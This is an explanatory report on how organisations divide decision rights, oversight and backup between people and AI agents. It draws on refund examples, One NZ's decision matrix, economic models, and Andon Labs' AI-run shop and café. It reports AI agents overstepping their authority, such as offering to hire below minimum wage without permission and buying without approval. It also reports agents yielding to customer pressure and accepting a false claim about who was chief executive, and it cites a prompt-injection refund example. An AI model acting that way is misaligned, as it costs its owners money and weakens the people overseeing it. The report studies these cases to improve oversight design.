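# Decision rights, human oversight and backup when AI systems run operations

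## Decision rights, oversight and backup: the basic ideas

Organisations now let AI systems make many of the decisions that keep a business or public service running from hour to hour. These systems set prices, change live software, drive taxis and draw up staff rotas. Many of the newer ones are AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by acting through software tools. An agent handling a shop's customer service, for example, can look up an order, work out the refund and send it. Whoever deploys such a system has to settle who has the power to decide, who can check or stop the system, and what takes over when it fails.

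Long before AI agents existed, engineers used scales to describe how people and machines divide work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. A simpler scale of four arrangements, illustrated here with a refund, is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

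### One refund, four arrangements

A customer asks for an £80 refund on a coat 38 days after buying it. The shop normally accepts returns for 30 days, but it promised longer to anyone who bought in December, as this customer did. A person or a system has to notice that exception. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it requires judgement and involves exceptions that fixed rules handle badly.

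Suppose a clerk decides whether to refund customers. An AI system may fetch the order and summarise the customer's email, but the clerk reads the policy and pays the refund. The clerk holds a decision right, which is the recognised power to make a given kind of decision without asking anyone else. This clerk can refund up to £200 and must escalate anything larger to a manager. Escalation means passing a decision from the system to a person, or from one person to a more senior one. The clerk also has operational authority, which means decision rights over day-to-day running, where decisions take effect at once or nearly so. The directors who chose to extend the December returns period used a decision right too, but not operational authority, because weeks passed before any customer felt the effect and colleagues had time to object.

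The AI agent could instead do the reading. It finds the order, applies the policy and proposes an £80 refund, but no money moves until the clerk clicks "approve". This is prior approval, which means a person must agree before the system's action takes effect. It is also called having a human in the loop. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office software, handles about 30% of its own IT requests this way, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). When a connection between two systems fails, for instance, the agent checks the logs, identifies the probable cause and writes up a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve before anything runs. A company can also require approval only above some threshold. OpenAI, for example, recommends human oversight of large refunds until there is more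 confidence in the agent.

Under supervision, the agent pays the £80 without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can intervene (a human on the loop). The clerk might see refunds scroll past on a screen, with one button to hold a refund and another to pause the agent.

Finally, the AI can decide alone. Nobody watches the refunds as they go out, and the shop learns of a mistake from a complaint or a later audit. About 60% of the requests at Dayos, such as password resets, come close to this. The agent handles them with the employee who asked for help, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample in biweekly audits. Dayos keeps the remaining 10%, which includes security changes, away from the agent entirely. Dayos sorted the requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

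That sorting doesn't depend on how capable the model is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action or let a weak one run by itself on a simple job. Their scale has five levels, named for the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer). The extra levels in the middle are for a person and an agent planning a long task together, and a refund is too small for that. The observer can read the agent's logs and has one control, an emergency off-switch.

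A shop can add a hard limit to any of the four arrangements. A hard limit is a restriction on a system's actions that outside software or hardware enforces automatically. For example, the payment system might reject every refund above £200, whatever the agent sends. An instruction telling the agent not to make refunds above £200 is not a hard limit, because it works only if the agent follows it. IMDA advises organisations to prefer external limits because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. OpenAI gives the example of a customer message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. A hard limit of £200 would block that refund even if the agent obeyed the message. A thousand mistaken refunds of £80 would still pass, so the shop also needs a limit on the day's total.

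### Who really decides

Prior approval gives the clerk the right to decide, but the clerk may not control the decision in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In their model, a subordinate studies the options and recommends one, and the boss can always overrule. But a boss who has not had time to study the options, and who believes the subordinate's aims are close enough to the firm's, does best to accept the recommendation, since an uninformed choice would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority. Overload and urgency make this more likely.

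A clerk who approves an AI agent's proposals can end up in the boss's position. Suppose the agent sends 400 proposals in an eight-hour shift, and the clerk needs three minutes to check each one properly by opening the order, finding the purchase date and reading the returns policy. The clerk can check 160 and must approve the other 240 on trust. For those 240, the AI holds the real authority, although the clerk still has the formal right to decide. This is hard to prevent because approving on trust is a sensible use of limited time when the agent is nearly always right. Feng and colleagues make a related point that an agent that needs only a simple click from its user to start earning money is about as risky as one that needs no click.

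Someone who never sees the refund can also hold the real authority over it. If a manager writes a returns policy so detailed that it allows only one answer in each case, the manager controls the outcome, and an agent that "decides alone" has little left to decide. For this reason, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, distinguishes autonomy, the degree to which an agent determines how to pursue its objective, from authority, the permissions the organisation has granted it. A scripted agent with access to the shop's bank account has little autonomy but a great deal of authority.

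To find out who really decides, the shop could track how often reviewers reject or change the agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, as IMDA suggests. Few rejections and fast responses may mean that reviewers are approving proposals without properly checking them. This is a useful warning sign but a poor measure, since a very good agent would also produce few rejections. The World Economic Forum recommends regular exercises on cases whose right answer is already known, which can help distinguish careless review from a good agent. For example, the shop could put twenty wrong refunds in the queue and count how many the clerk stops. There is little research on how decision authority is divided between people and AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on AI and the design of work and found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds that authority.

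### Deciding, stopping and carrying on

At the refund desk, the question of who is "in control" of the AI system needs at least three answers, although people often expect a single name. The agent is allowed to decide, and the shift supervisor is allowed to stop it or reverse what it has done. Somebody must also be able to carry on with refunds if the agent is unavailable because of a fault, a supplier's outage or the supervisor's decision to switch it off.

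A business can easily have one of these powers without the others. Suppose that on a busy January afternoon the supervisor notices that the agent has been ignoring the December promise. She rightly pauses it, and several hundred customers start to wait. If no clerk has a login for the payment system, the shop can stop the agent but has no way to carry on its work. Next time the supervisor will hesitate to pause the agent, because she knows customers will be left waiting. A weak backup therefore weakens oversight, even though she still has the formal right to intervene.

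Stopping an agent also differs from reversing its decisions, because a pause prevents further bad refunds but doesn't correct earlier ones. The shop can fix a wrongful refusal by paying, but recovering an overpayment is slow and antagonizes the customer. Aghion and Tirole also cover the case where a subordinate may act without approval and reversal is costly. The boss then overrules a decision only if the loss from letting it stand exceeds the cost of undoing it. Supervision therefore lets small errors through by design. The losses are tolerable when errors are rare and unrelated, but they add up when the agent makes the same small error all day.

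In its playbook, the World Economic Forum recommends that organisations be able to pause an agent, revoke its access and undo its work without delay. It also recommends naming one person who is on call to intervene while the agent is running and another who approves the agent's authority and any later expansion of it, with an agreed way to escalate disagreements between them.

Legal responsibility does not move when a decision right moves. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, works through the refund case in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). A business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent, and a breach can cost it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA expects someone with suitable experience to review the agent's exchanges with customers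 regularly. One example it gives of a problem is an agent that does not always take an extended returns policy into account. Liability gives a company a reason to plan how to stop the agent and continue operating without it, but a company can be liable for every refund and still employ nobody who knows how to stop the agent.

### What takes over

Redundancy is spare capacity, human or technical, that can do the job when the usual decision-maker fails. The fallback is the system, person or safe state that operations switch to after the failure. Redundancy comes in several forms, each of which protects against a different problem.

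A standby is a backup that takes over when the main agent fails. The shop might keep a second agent from another supplier, or a clerk on call. For the handover to work, something has to detect the failure, and the standby needs current records, or it will repeat payments the main agent has already made to customers. The failure is easy to detect if the agent stops responding, but not if it keeps working and gives wrong answers.

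With parallel checkers, two systems examine the same refund request and the shop pays only if they agree. This catches some errors before any money moves, but if either system fails, every refund is held up. Someone also needs the right to settle disagreements. IMDA describes a customer support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks those above a certain size. Each may be doing what its owner set it up to do, but the customer gets no answer until a person with authority over both agents intervenes.

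A safe stopped state, in which the agent stops paying and requests collect in a queue, is cheaper than either. IMDA recommends that systems deny an action by default when the people who should approve it are unreachable. This works well for an £80 coat, because a day's delay does little harm. It works badly for operations that cannot stop and wait for instructions, such as an aircraft in flight.

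The last form of backup is staff who can still do the work by hand, and organisations lose it without noticing. Agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks on which new employees used to learn the job, and IMDA warns that users may then no longer know how to perform critical processes when the agents malfunction. The clerk who approves 240 proposals a day on trust gets no practice at deciding them. The organisation chart shows that clerk as both overseer and backup, but the clerk may be unable to do either job when the agent is down in January and there is a queue at the desk.

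Spare capacity helps little if an operation has a single point of failure, which is one component, person or supplier whose loss stops all of it. Two refund agents and three trained clerks can't issue refunds if the only payment system goes down, or if its passwords need resetting and the one employee who can do that is unreachable.

Common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate components fail for one shared reason, is harder to see in advance. How useful a second system is depends on how often it fails together with the first. The shop's two agents may come from different vendors who both build on the same underlying model. Or the models may differ, but both agents read the same out-of-date policy page, so both refuse the coat and their agreement looks like confirmation. The World Economic Forum points out that many agents in one organisation may share a model, and that a weakness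 in it can then spread to all of them at once. Shared tools and supporting software carry the same risk. Two clerks who learned the rules from the same mistaken memo will also make the same mistake.

### One decision-maker or many

These ideas affect how many decisions an organisation should leave with one agent, human or machine. There is a good case for leaving many with one. If one agent handles every refund, no request waits while departments pass it around, and two customers with the same coat and the same receipt get the same answer. A customer who complains or a regulator who asks can trace the decision to one place. Mistakes are also quick to fix, because the shop can correct the December rule once and every later refund will be right.

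The same facts also support the case against concentrating decisions. Before that correction, every December customer got the wrong answer. Ten clerks would also have made mistakes, probably more of them, but not all the same one, and a clerk who refused a coat might have overheard a colleague accepting one. A sole decision-maker has no colleague to overhear, and when it is unavailable, nobody handles refunds.

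The same benefits and risks arise when a person makes all the decisions. If a shop manager insists on settling every refund, the staff know whom to ask and customers get consistent treatment. But if the manager wrongly believes that the December promise excludes sale items, nobody who bought a sale coat gets the extension, and when the manager goes on holiday, refunds stop. The risks are greater with software because a manager can only read so much. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded boss keeps formal authority but loses real authority to subordinates, so decisions tend to become less concentrated as a business grows. Software that can handle ten times as many refunds can keep making all the decisions, and its errors grow with its workload.

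Published advice on how far to split the work conflicts. IMDA tells organisations that deploy OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to avoid a single "all-powerful" agent and to use several with narrow, clearly defined roles. OpenAI tells developers to get as much as they can out of one agent first, because extra agents add complexity and overhead. IMDA is concerned about how much damage one agent with unrestricted access could do, while OpenAI is concerned about whether the system works and can be maintained. Splitting the refund desk among five agents limits what each can reach, but it also creates handovers where requests can get lost. If all five run on one model, they also still share a common cause of failure.

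The shop can concentrate some functions more than others. One agent can hold the decision right over ordinary refunds, for speed and consistency, while the payment system enforces the limits and a supervisor can pause the agent. Two clerks can process a batch by hand every week to keep the skill. They are slower than the agent, and they look like a waste of money in any week when it works properly.

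## How a telecoms company divides decisions between staff and AI agents

One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecoms provider, had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026. For each agent, it has to settle which decisions the agent makes and which go to staff, as the shop does at its refund desk. One NZ's *The Trust Imperative* (2026), a report on public attitudes to AI, gives the company's rule as "AI first, human where it matters most". The hard part is working out where that is. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, the AI Decision Matrix, and uses One NZ as its main example. The paper was written for the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), which studies how large companies manage technology.

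### Sorting by ambiguity and risk

The matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how unclear the answer is from the data alone. Risk is how much damage a wrong answer does and how hard it is to reverse. Each can be low or high, which gives four types of decision.

| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Picking the customers who will receive a marketing campaign | AI acts, and a human process owner watches for patterns |
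| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan or opening a support ticket | AI acts within limits that people set, and people handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Producing ideas and content for a campaign | People and AI work out the task together, and people judge the results |
| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | AI analyses and recommends, and executives lead |

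Riskier decisions at One NZ don't always get more human review today. The agent in the routine group turns a marketer's request into a database query, which has cut the time needed to build a campaign audience by 60%, but marketers still review and approve every audience before a campaign goes out. In the riskier consequential group, agents already resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app. One NZ judged that involving a person in every question would slow the service without necessarily improving the answers.

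In the strategic group, people may also control less than the table suggests. Fifteen agents analyse network data, other agents coordinate them, and a "power supervisor" agent recommends how to manage electricity use. Executives then weigh reliability, cost and customer experience. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI, warns that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still give final approval. If the agent presents three ways to save power during an outage and omits a fourth, the executives will probably choose from those three.

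The matrix also treats each decision separately, although the effect of an agent's autonomy can depend on the agent's position in a chain. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, tested this in a simulated beer supply chain. Greater autonomy helped the companies furthest from the customer and harmed those closest, and overall it was only weakly related to cost.

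### Who may move a decision

At One NZ, the business unit that will use an agent defines its task, and a central team builds the agent. Before an agent goes into use, it must have a named business owner who answers for its results. The chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciles financial records, and a finance specialist in the AI team looked after it day to day.

Senior leaders set the outer limits. One of their rules is that One NZ must never get a price wrong for a customer, and the company uses this rule to decide which customer interactions need a person. The company starts new agents with a small group of customers and expands their use after checking the outcomes. The marketing teams themselves may give the audience-building agent more autonomy as they gain confidence. Sebastian and colleagues don't specify an error rate, number of cases or trial length required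 before an agent gets more authority.

Agents can also take on decisions gradually. One NZ's marketers first used agents to write content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, adapting to how customers respond. Sebastian and colleagues describe this as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions, which raises new questions about accountability. One NZ has also been adding closed-loop automation, in which the system acts on its own analysis, to its network agents' work, the area where executives are supposed to lead.

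Holmström (2026) argues in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* that every such step should be a new decision to grant authority, because an agent that does one task well may fail at a similar-looking one. He proposes an internal record for each workflow, called a "delegation contract". The workflow's manager proposes using an agent, technical staff supply evidence that it can do the work, and risk and legal staff review the terms. A senior business owner then approves the level of autonomy.

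Holmström gives the example of a billing agent that at first only drafts replies. Later it may send a standard message about an invoice if the ledger matches, the company has approved the wording and nothing in the case requires escalation. A case goes to a person if it involves contradictory records, repeated complaints or any mention of hardship or fraud. The agent may never waive a fee. The company reviews the contract after a model update, a policy change or an incident, and can withdraw the agent's authority. The example supplies much of the detail missing from the account of One NZ, but it is a proposal, and Holmström has not tested whether companies that adopt it make fewer mistakes.

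### What executives' accounts leave out

Sebastian and colleagues draw on about thirty interviews from 2025 and 2026 with 27 executives at nine companies in telecoms, financial services, manufacturing and law. The interviews are a reasonable way to learn how senior people think decisions should be divided, but most of the interviewees were chief information officers, heads of AI and data, or others who run or sponsor these systems. The One NZ material comes from an earlier briefing, a video interview with the company's head of AI and data, and text that the company approved. Member companies fund MIT CISR, although One NZ isn't on its list of members.

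Interviews like these can't show how often agents make mistakes or whether reviewers catch them. They also can't show whether the matrix improves anything, because there is no comparison with similar companies that don't use it. The 60% figure is hard to interpret without a definition of "resolved", since a customer who gives up may close the app just as a satisfied one does. One NZ's own survey gives some reason to worry about this. Among 735 New Zealanders who had used AI-powered services from any organisation, 33% said the service had made it difficult to reach a human and 31% said it had given them incorrect or misleading information. The survey doesn't single out One NZ, so it doesn't measure how well the company's own agents perform.

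Wright (2026), in *How One NZ cut provisioning time from 10 days to 10 minutes*, reports that activating a mobile service for a business customer once took up to ten days and can now take under ten minutes. This is the company's best-known result, but it also calls for caution because Wright runs automation at One NZ and the article promotes the supplier whose software made the change. The figures also compare the old worst case with what may be the new best case. The saving is probably large, but much of it may come from connecting separate computer systems, which would help whether staff or AI agents made the decisions. One NZ is now extending the software to finance, risk and fraud.

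### Why authority affects effort

People work harder on decisions they control, which gives economists a reason to doubt that a company should give each decision to whoever makes it best.

Aghion and Tirole's model shows how an overloaded boss loses real authority and why she might deliberately give formal authority to a subordinate. The subordinate has to work to find out which options are good. If the boss keeps the right to decide, his work is wasted whenever she has also studied the options, because she then picks her own favourite.

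Let E be the probability that the boss learns about the options, and b the subordinate's gain from getting his own favourite. If the boss has the final say, the subordinate's benefit from a little more effort is proportional to (1 − E)b. If he has the final say, it is proportional to (1 − βE)b, where β is the fraction of b that he gets from the boss's favourite. Since β is at most 1, he makes at least as much effort when he has the final say. The drawback is that when both have studied the options, he chooses his own favourite rather than what suits the firm.

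Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should delegate decisions that matter little to it and a lot to the subordinate, and keep decisions it already understands well from experience. They note that companies tend to keep advertising and long-term investment at headquarters and leave purchasing to the divisions. The matrix's risk dimension covers part of this, but the matrix has no dimension for effort.

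*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm with an AI in the boss's role. The AI finds the best option for the firm with probability E, at no extra cost, and otherwise recommends nothing. The firm chooses whether the AI or the employee has the final say.

In an invented example that uses the paper's equations, a telecoms company needs a service plan for each large customer. The best plan earns the company $100. The employee prefers a plan that is easier to set up, which earns $90, and having no plan earns nothing. The AI finds the best plan 70% of the time. Here b is 0.8, β is 0.5, and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort.

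| Arrangement | How often the employee works out the options | Average earnings per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Employee alone, no AI | 80% | $72.00 |
| AI has the final say | 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 24% | $76.48 |
| Employee has the final say, with the AI as backup | 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 52% | $80.40 |

The firm earns more when the employee has the final say, even though the AI finds a plan more often (in 70% of cases against 52%) and its plans are worth more. When the AI has the final say, the firm earns $100 in the 70% of cases where the AI finds a plan. In the other 30%, the firm depends on an employee who has usually stopped looking, or has "fallen asleep at the wheel", as Athey and colleagues put it. When the employee has the final say, the employee finds a plan in 52% of cases and uses the AI's suggestion, if there is one, in the rest.

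Once the AI is good enough, the firm earns slightly more by letting it decide. If the AI finds the best plan 90% of the time, the firm earns $90.72, against $90.00 otherwise. A weak AI with the final say can leave the firm worse off than having no AI. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, earnings fall to $66.08, because the firm loses more from the employee's reduced effort than it gains from the AI.

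Athey and colleagues also conclude that a firm may do best with an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or one whose choices its employees dislike, because either keeps people alert. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, describes how this might work in hiring. Managers who favour applicants like themselves would read applications more carefully if an unbiased AI would choose whenever they didn't. But they would use what they learned to argue for the applicants they already favoured, so the firm would get more effort without removing the bias.

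All of this is theory, with no data on how employees behave. The basic model also assumes that an AI gives no answer when it lacks the right one, whereas a language model may produce a convincing but wrong plan. And a firm can motivate staff in other ways, such as testing them with planted errors. Even so, the argument points to a weakness in the consequential group of the matrix, because a person who monitors an agent and rarely changes the outcome has little reason to keep studying the cases.

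### The break-even cost of an error

How high does the risk have to be before a person should decide? Suppose customers ask a telecoms company to cancel late fees. The AI gets 3% of cases wrong and a person gets 2% wrong, but human handling costs $4 more per case. If the average error costs C dollars, the AI's errors cost 0.03C per case, while using a person costs 4 + 0.02C. The two are equal when

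C = 4 / (0.03 − 0.02) = $400.

The AI should decide when an error would cost less than $400, even though it makes more mistakes than a person. If an error costs $50, the AI costs $1.50 a case and the person $5. If an error costs $1,000, the AI costs $30 and the person $24.

The break-even cost depends heavily on the gap between the error rates. If the person becomes inattentive, as Athey and colleagues fear, and gets 2.8% of cases wrong, the break-even cost rises to 4 / 0.002 = $2,000, so human handling is worth paying for in far fewer cases. The calculation also assumes that the person decides each case afresh, whereas someone reviewing the AI's decisions may overturn some that were correct.

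Delay can favour either the AI agent or a person. If customers wait two days for a person and the wait costs the company $2 a case in goodwill, the break-even cost rises to $600. But if a customer discovers the AI's mistake only on the next monthly bill, the mistake costs more, which favours having a person decide.

An average can also hide irreversible harm. Ninety-nine errors at $10 each and one at $39,010 average exactly $400. The expensive one might be a customer whose line the system disconnected just before they needed an ambulance, which no account credit can put right. A hard limit that bars the AI from disconnecting lines makes more sense than averaging disconnections in with late fees.

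Finally, the sum assumes that errors occur independently. If they do, an AI with a 3% error rate that handles 10,000 cases a day will make about 300 errors a day, usually between 265 and 335, and a team that can correct 400 a day will keep up. But a faulty update could produce the same 3% average by making the AI get every case wrong on three days out of a hundred and none wrong on the others. The team would then need 25 days to correct the errors from each bad day. A second AI system wouldn't necessarily help, since it might share the fault.

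The company also has to measure the error rates, and small trials don't measure them precisely. In a trial of 500 cases, an AI with a true error rate of 3% would usually show a rate between 1.5% and 4.5%, so the company couldn't tell whether it was better or worse than a person with a 2% error rate. Measuring the AI's rate to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 cases, and the supplier may have updated the model by the time the company has run that many.

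### Letting authority rise and fall

If reliability keeps changing, the division of authority could change with it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes to treat authority as a weight between 0 and 1 that a separate control system keeps adjusting:

decision carried out = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

The reference recommendation comes from an established process that the organisation has validated independently. The weight α sets how much the AI's recommendation counts, from 0, where it has no influence, to 1, where the AI decides alone. Dixon's tests concern investment. If the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund in shares, the reference process recommends 50%, and α is 0.4, the fund puts 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62% in shares.

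At each step the control system updates its estimate of current conditions, such as whether the market is calm or falling. It then calculates a warning measure, "Belief-at-Risk", as H × (1 + D) × C. H is how uncertain the estimate is, D is how sharply it has just changed, and C is the loss to expect if the estimate is right. The system looks ahead and picks the weight with the best expected return after several penalties. One penalty grows with both the AI's authority and Belief-at-Risk, so authority tends to fall when conditions become uncertain or dangerous. The AI can't gain authority just by claiming to be confident. When Dixon changed only the AI's stated confidence, the weight stayed the same.

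Dixon tested the scheme in simulation and by replaying real past market data with stored AI outputs, some of which he had deliberately made worse. None of the tests was live in an organisation. In 500 simulated runs with an AI that broke down partway through, following the AI alone lost 2.5% a year on average, while the adaptive scheme gained 5.6%. The reference process alone gained 5.3%, so nearly all the benefit came from having that process to fall back on. With an excellent AI, the scheme gained less than the AI alone, at 6.1% a year compared with 8.9%.

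Dixon also compared the scheme with five simpler rules. The scheme scored best in three of four simulated conditions, but a simpler rule scored best in the fourth, where the AI was persistently poor. The score measures much the same things the scheme is designed to optimise, which gives the scheme an advantage. On return relative to risk, the scheme only tied on average rank with a rule that trusts the AI above a set level of confidence.

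The replay on real market data was less encouraging. The average weight on the AI rose from 0.17 with unreliable outputs to 0.54 with reliable ones, as intended. But with reliable outputs, the scheme's Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk, was 0.39, compared with 1.56 for the AI alone. In another replay, Dixon improved the AI's evidence step by step. The AI's authority rose from 0.26 to 0.76, as Dixon intended, but the scheme's decisions got worse, with its Sharpe ratio falling from 1.54 to −0.08.

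One NZ would also have trouble copying the formula directly, because a plan upgrade can't be partly carried out. It could instead give the agent 40% of the cases, or lower the limit on the value of changes the agent may make alone. Feedback would be slower too, since markets produce results every day and a wrong upgrade may go unnoticed until the bill arrives. To reduce the agent's weight, the company would need staff who still handle enough upgrades to be able to take over the agent's share.

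## AI agents managing a shop and a café

While each of One NZ's agents has a limited task, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems in real use, has put one agent in charge of almost everything in a small business. The company started in 2025 with a fridge of snacks in the office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each with an AI manager and human staff.

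| | Project Vend | Andon Market, San Francisco | Andon Café, Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claudius | Luna | Mona |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, probably Opus 4.8 by August | Google's Gemini |
| Decisions the agent held | What to stock, prices, when to restock, replies to customers | Brand, stock, prices, opening hours, hiring, rotas | Suppliers, menu prices, hiring, accounts, permit applications |
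| What people kept | Approving purchases, delivering goods, filling the fridge | Employment contracts, work on the shop floor, the final say on a dismissal | Making and serving the coffee |

The agents differed most in their power to spend money. Claudius could choose a product and find a supplier but, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), had no way to pay, so a person had to agree to every purchase. Luna has a company card. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told Luna to create a shop for under $100,000 and make a profit, according to SFist (2026). In its post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna lists a week's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreements with artists, and rota changes, none of which a person approved first. It passes problems such as a broken checkout tool to "the Board", its name for the people it answers to.

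A language model's description of its own work is weak evidence. But The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna also bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on the shop floor. Anyone who had to approve that order would probably have stopped it.

Andon Labs kept an important power by employing the shop's workers itself, with guaranteed pay. Its launch announcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), said "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," but added "For now."

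### A second agent as the boss

In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius set the shop's prices, Anthropic's staff talked them down, and the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced a plan to end the codes but was offering them again within days. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online.

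For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs supplied better tools and newer models. They also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and, in one message, told Claudius that every financial decision needed the chief executive's approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%. Nominally, Claudius's financial decisions were therefore subject to prior approval by another AI system.

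The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Claudius could also ask Cash for permission to treat a customer leniently. Cash refused more than a hundred of these requests and agreed about eight times as often, which implies roughly eight hundred or more approvals. Over the same period refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Trading discounts for refunds was a poor exchange, because the shop gives up part of the price with a discount and all of it with a refund. If ten customers each get 25% off a $20 item, the shop loses $50. Stopping eight of those discounts saves $40, but two extra refunds lose it again. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash.

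Anthropic's explanation is that the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model and so shared many blind spots. For example, an engineer asked Claudius to agree on a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash looked up wholesalers and proposed a fixed price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, with the two sides settling any difference from the January price. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract. Another employee told them, and Cash cancelled the plan. The agents' shared mistake fits the wider statistical evidence that AI models share errors.

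Project Vend can't confirm the explanation, though, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, and nobody tried a manager built on a different model. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful led them to run the business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Other companies also train their models to be helpful, so a manager built on another company's model might have been just as lenient.

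Procedures helped more than the manager, Cash, did. Claudius now had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its prices rose and its promised waits got longer, but both were realistic. The inventory system also began to display what Claudius had paid for each item. Checks like these supply facts the agent lacked, such as the supplier's real price, whereas Cash mostly applied the same judgement to the same facts a second time.

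Separate roles also helped. Anthropic added an agent called Clothius to design and order custom merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic partly credits the clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

Claudius still got confused about who was in charge. While staff were voting on a name for the chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius that an entire part of the company had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. Someone then suggested changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the election and now ran the business. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and return it to Cash.

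The episode was a joke among colleagues, but the weakness would matter in a real company. A rule that the chief executive approves every financial decision gives little protection if a customer can persuade the shopkeeper that the chief executive is someone else. An agent that needs approval shouldn't also keep track of who may give it. Claudius made a similar mistake about its own powers when it began negotiating to pay an employee $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge. It didn't mention that it needed Cash's approval until another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

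### How Luna came to dismiss a worker

Luna has the right to recruit. The Next Web reports that it advertised on the jobs site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to fifteen minutes. It also wrote a staff handbook, under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.

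One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, a rate at which the third late arrival would come on about the fourth shift. Once, when working alone, the worker opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna logged only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report by the technology publication The Decoder. Even those six should have been enough for a written warning if three of them fell within 30 days.

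Luna didn't apply the policy because, in Andon Labs' words, the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that runs for months has to save notes and look them up later, but a late arrival didn't prompt Luna to look up the handbook. A simple program that counted late arrivals and sent Luna the rule after the third would have solved this problem, much as the compulsory price check did for Claudius.

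People at Andon Labs eventually intervened. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes them asking Luna for "a deep memory search" of its guidelines and then telling it to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning. They replied that the worker had already had several formal conversations, including written warnings. Luna then reviewed the worker's full history and recommended dismissal, citing lateness, broken spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. People reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

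Published accounts disagree about who had given the earlier warnings. The Next Web writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. But TechFeed cites an earlier finding by Andon Labs that Luna and Mona together approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warning for any of 27 unexcused late arrivals. *全球首例* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a TIME report that Andon Labs staff had spoken to the worker in person, and that other employees said the AI manager had told them not to worry too much about being late. Most likely Luna sent mild reminders at best, and the formal warnings came from people. If so, people were already doing part of the manager's job, and Luna had no information about this until they provided it.

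Reports also disagree about which model Luna ran on. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. SFist reported Sonnet 4.6 at the launch in April, so Andon Labs probably upgraded Luna before August. It is unclear which model Luna was using when it overlooked the lateness.

Accounts also differ on who told the worker about the dismissal. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, reports that Luna did. Pirate Wires (2026), which visited the shop, reports that Luna recommended a conversation, which a person then had to hold. The Next Web and TechFeed also report that people carried out the dismissal.

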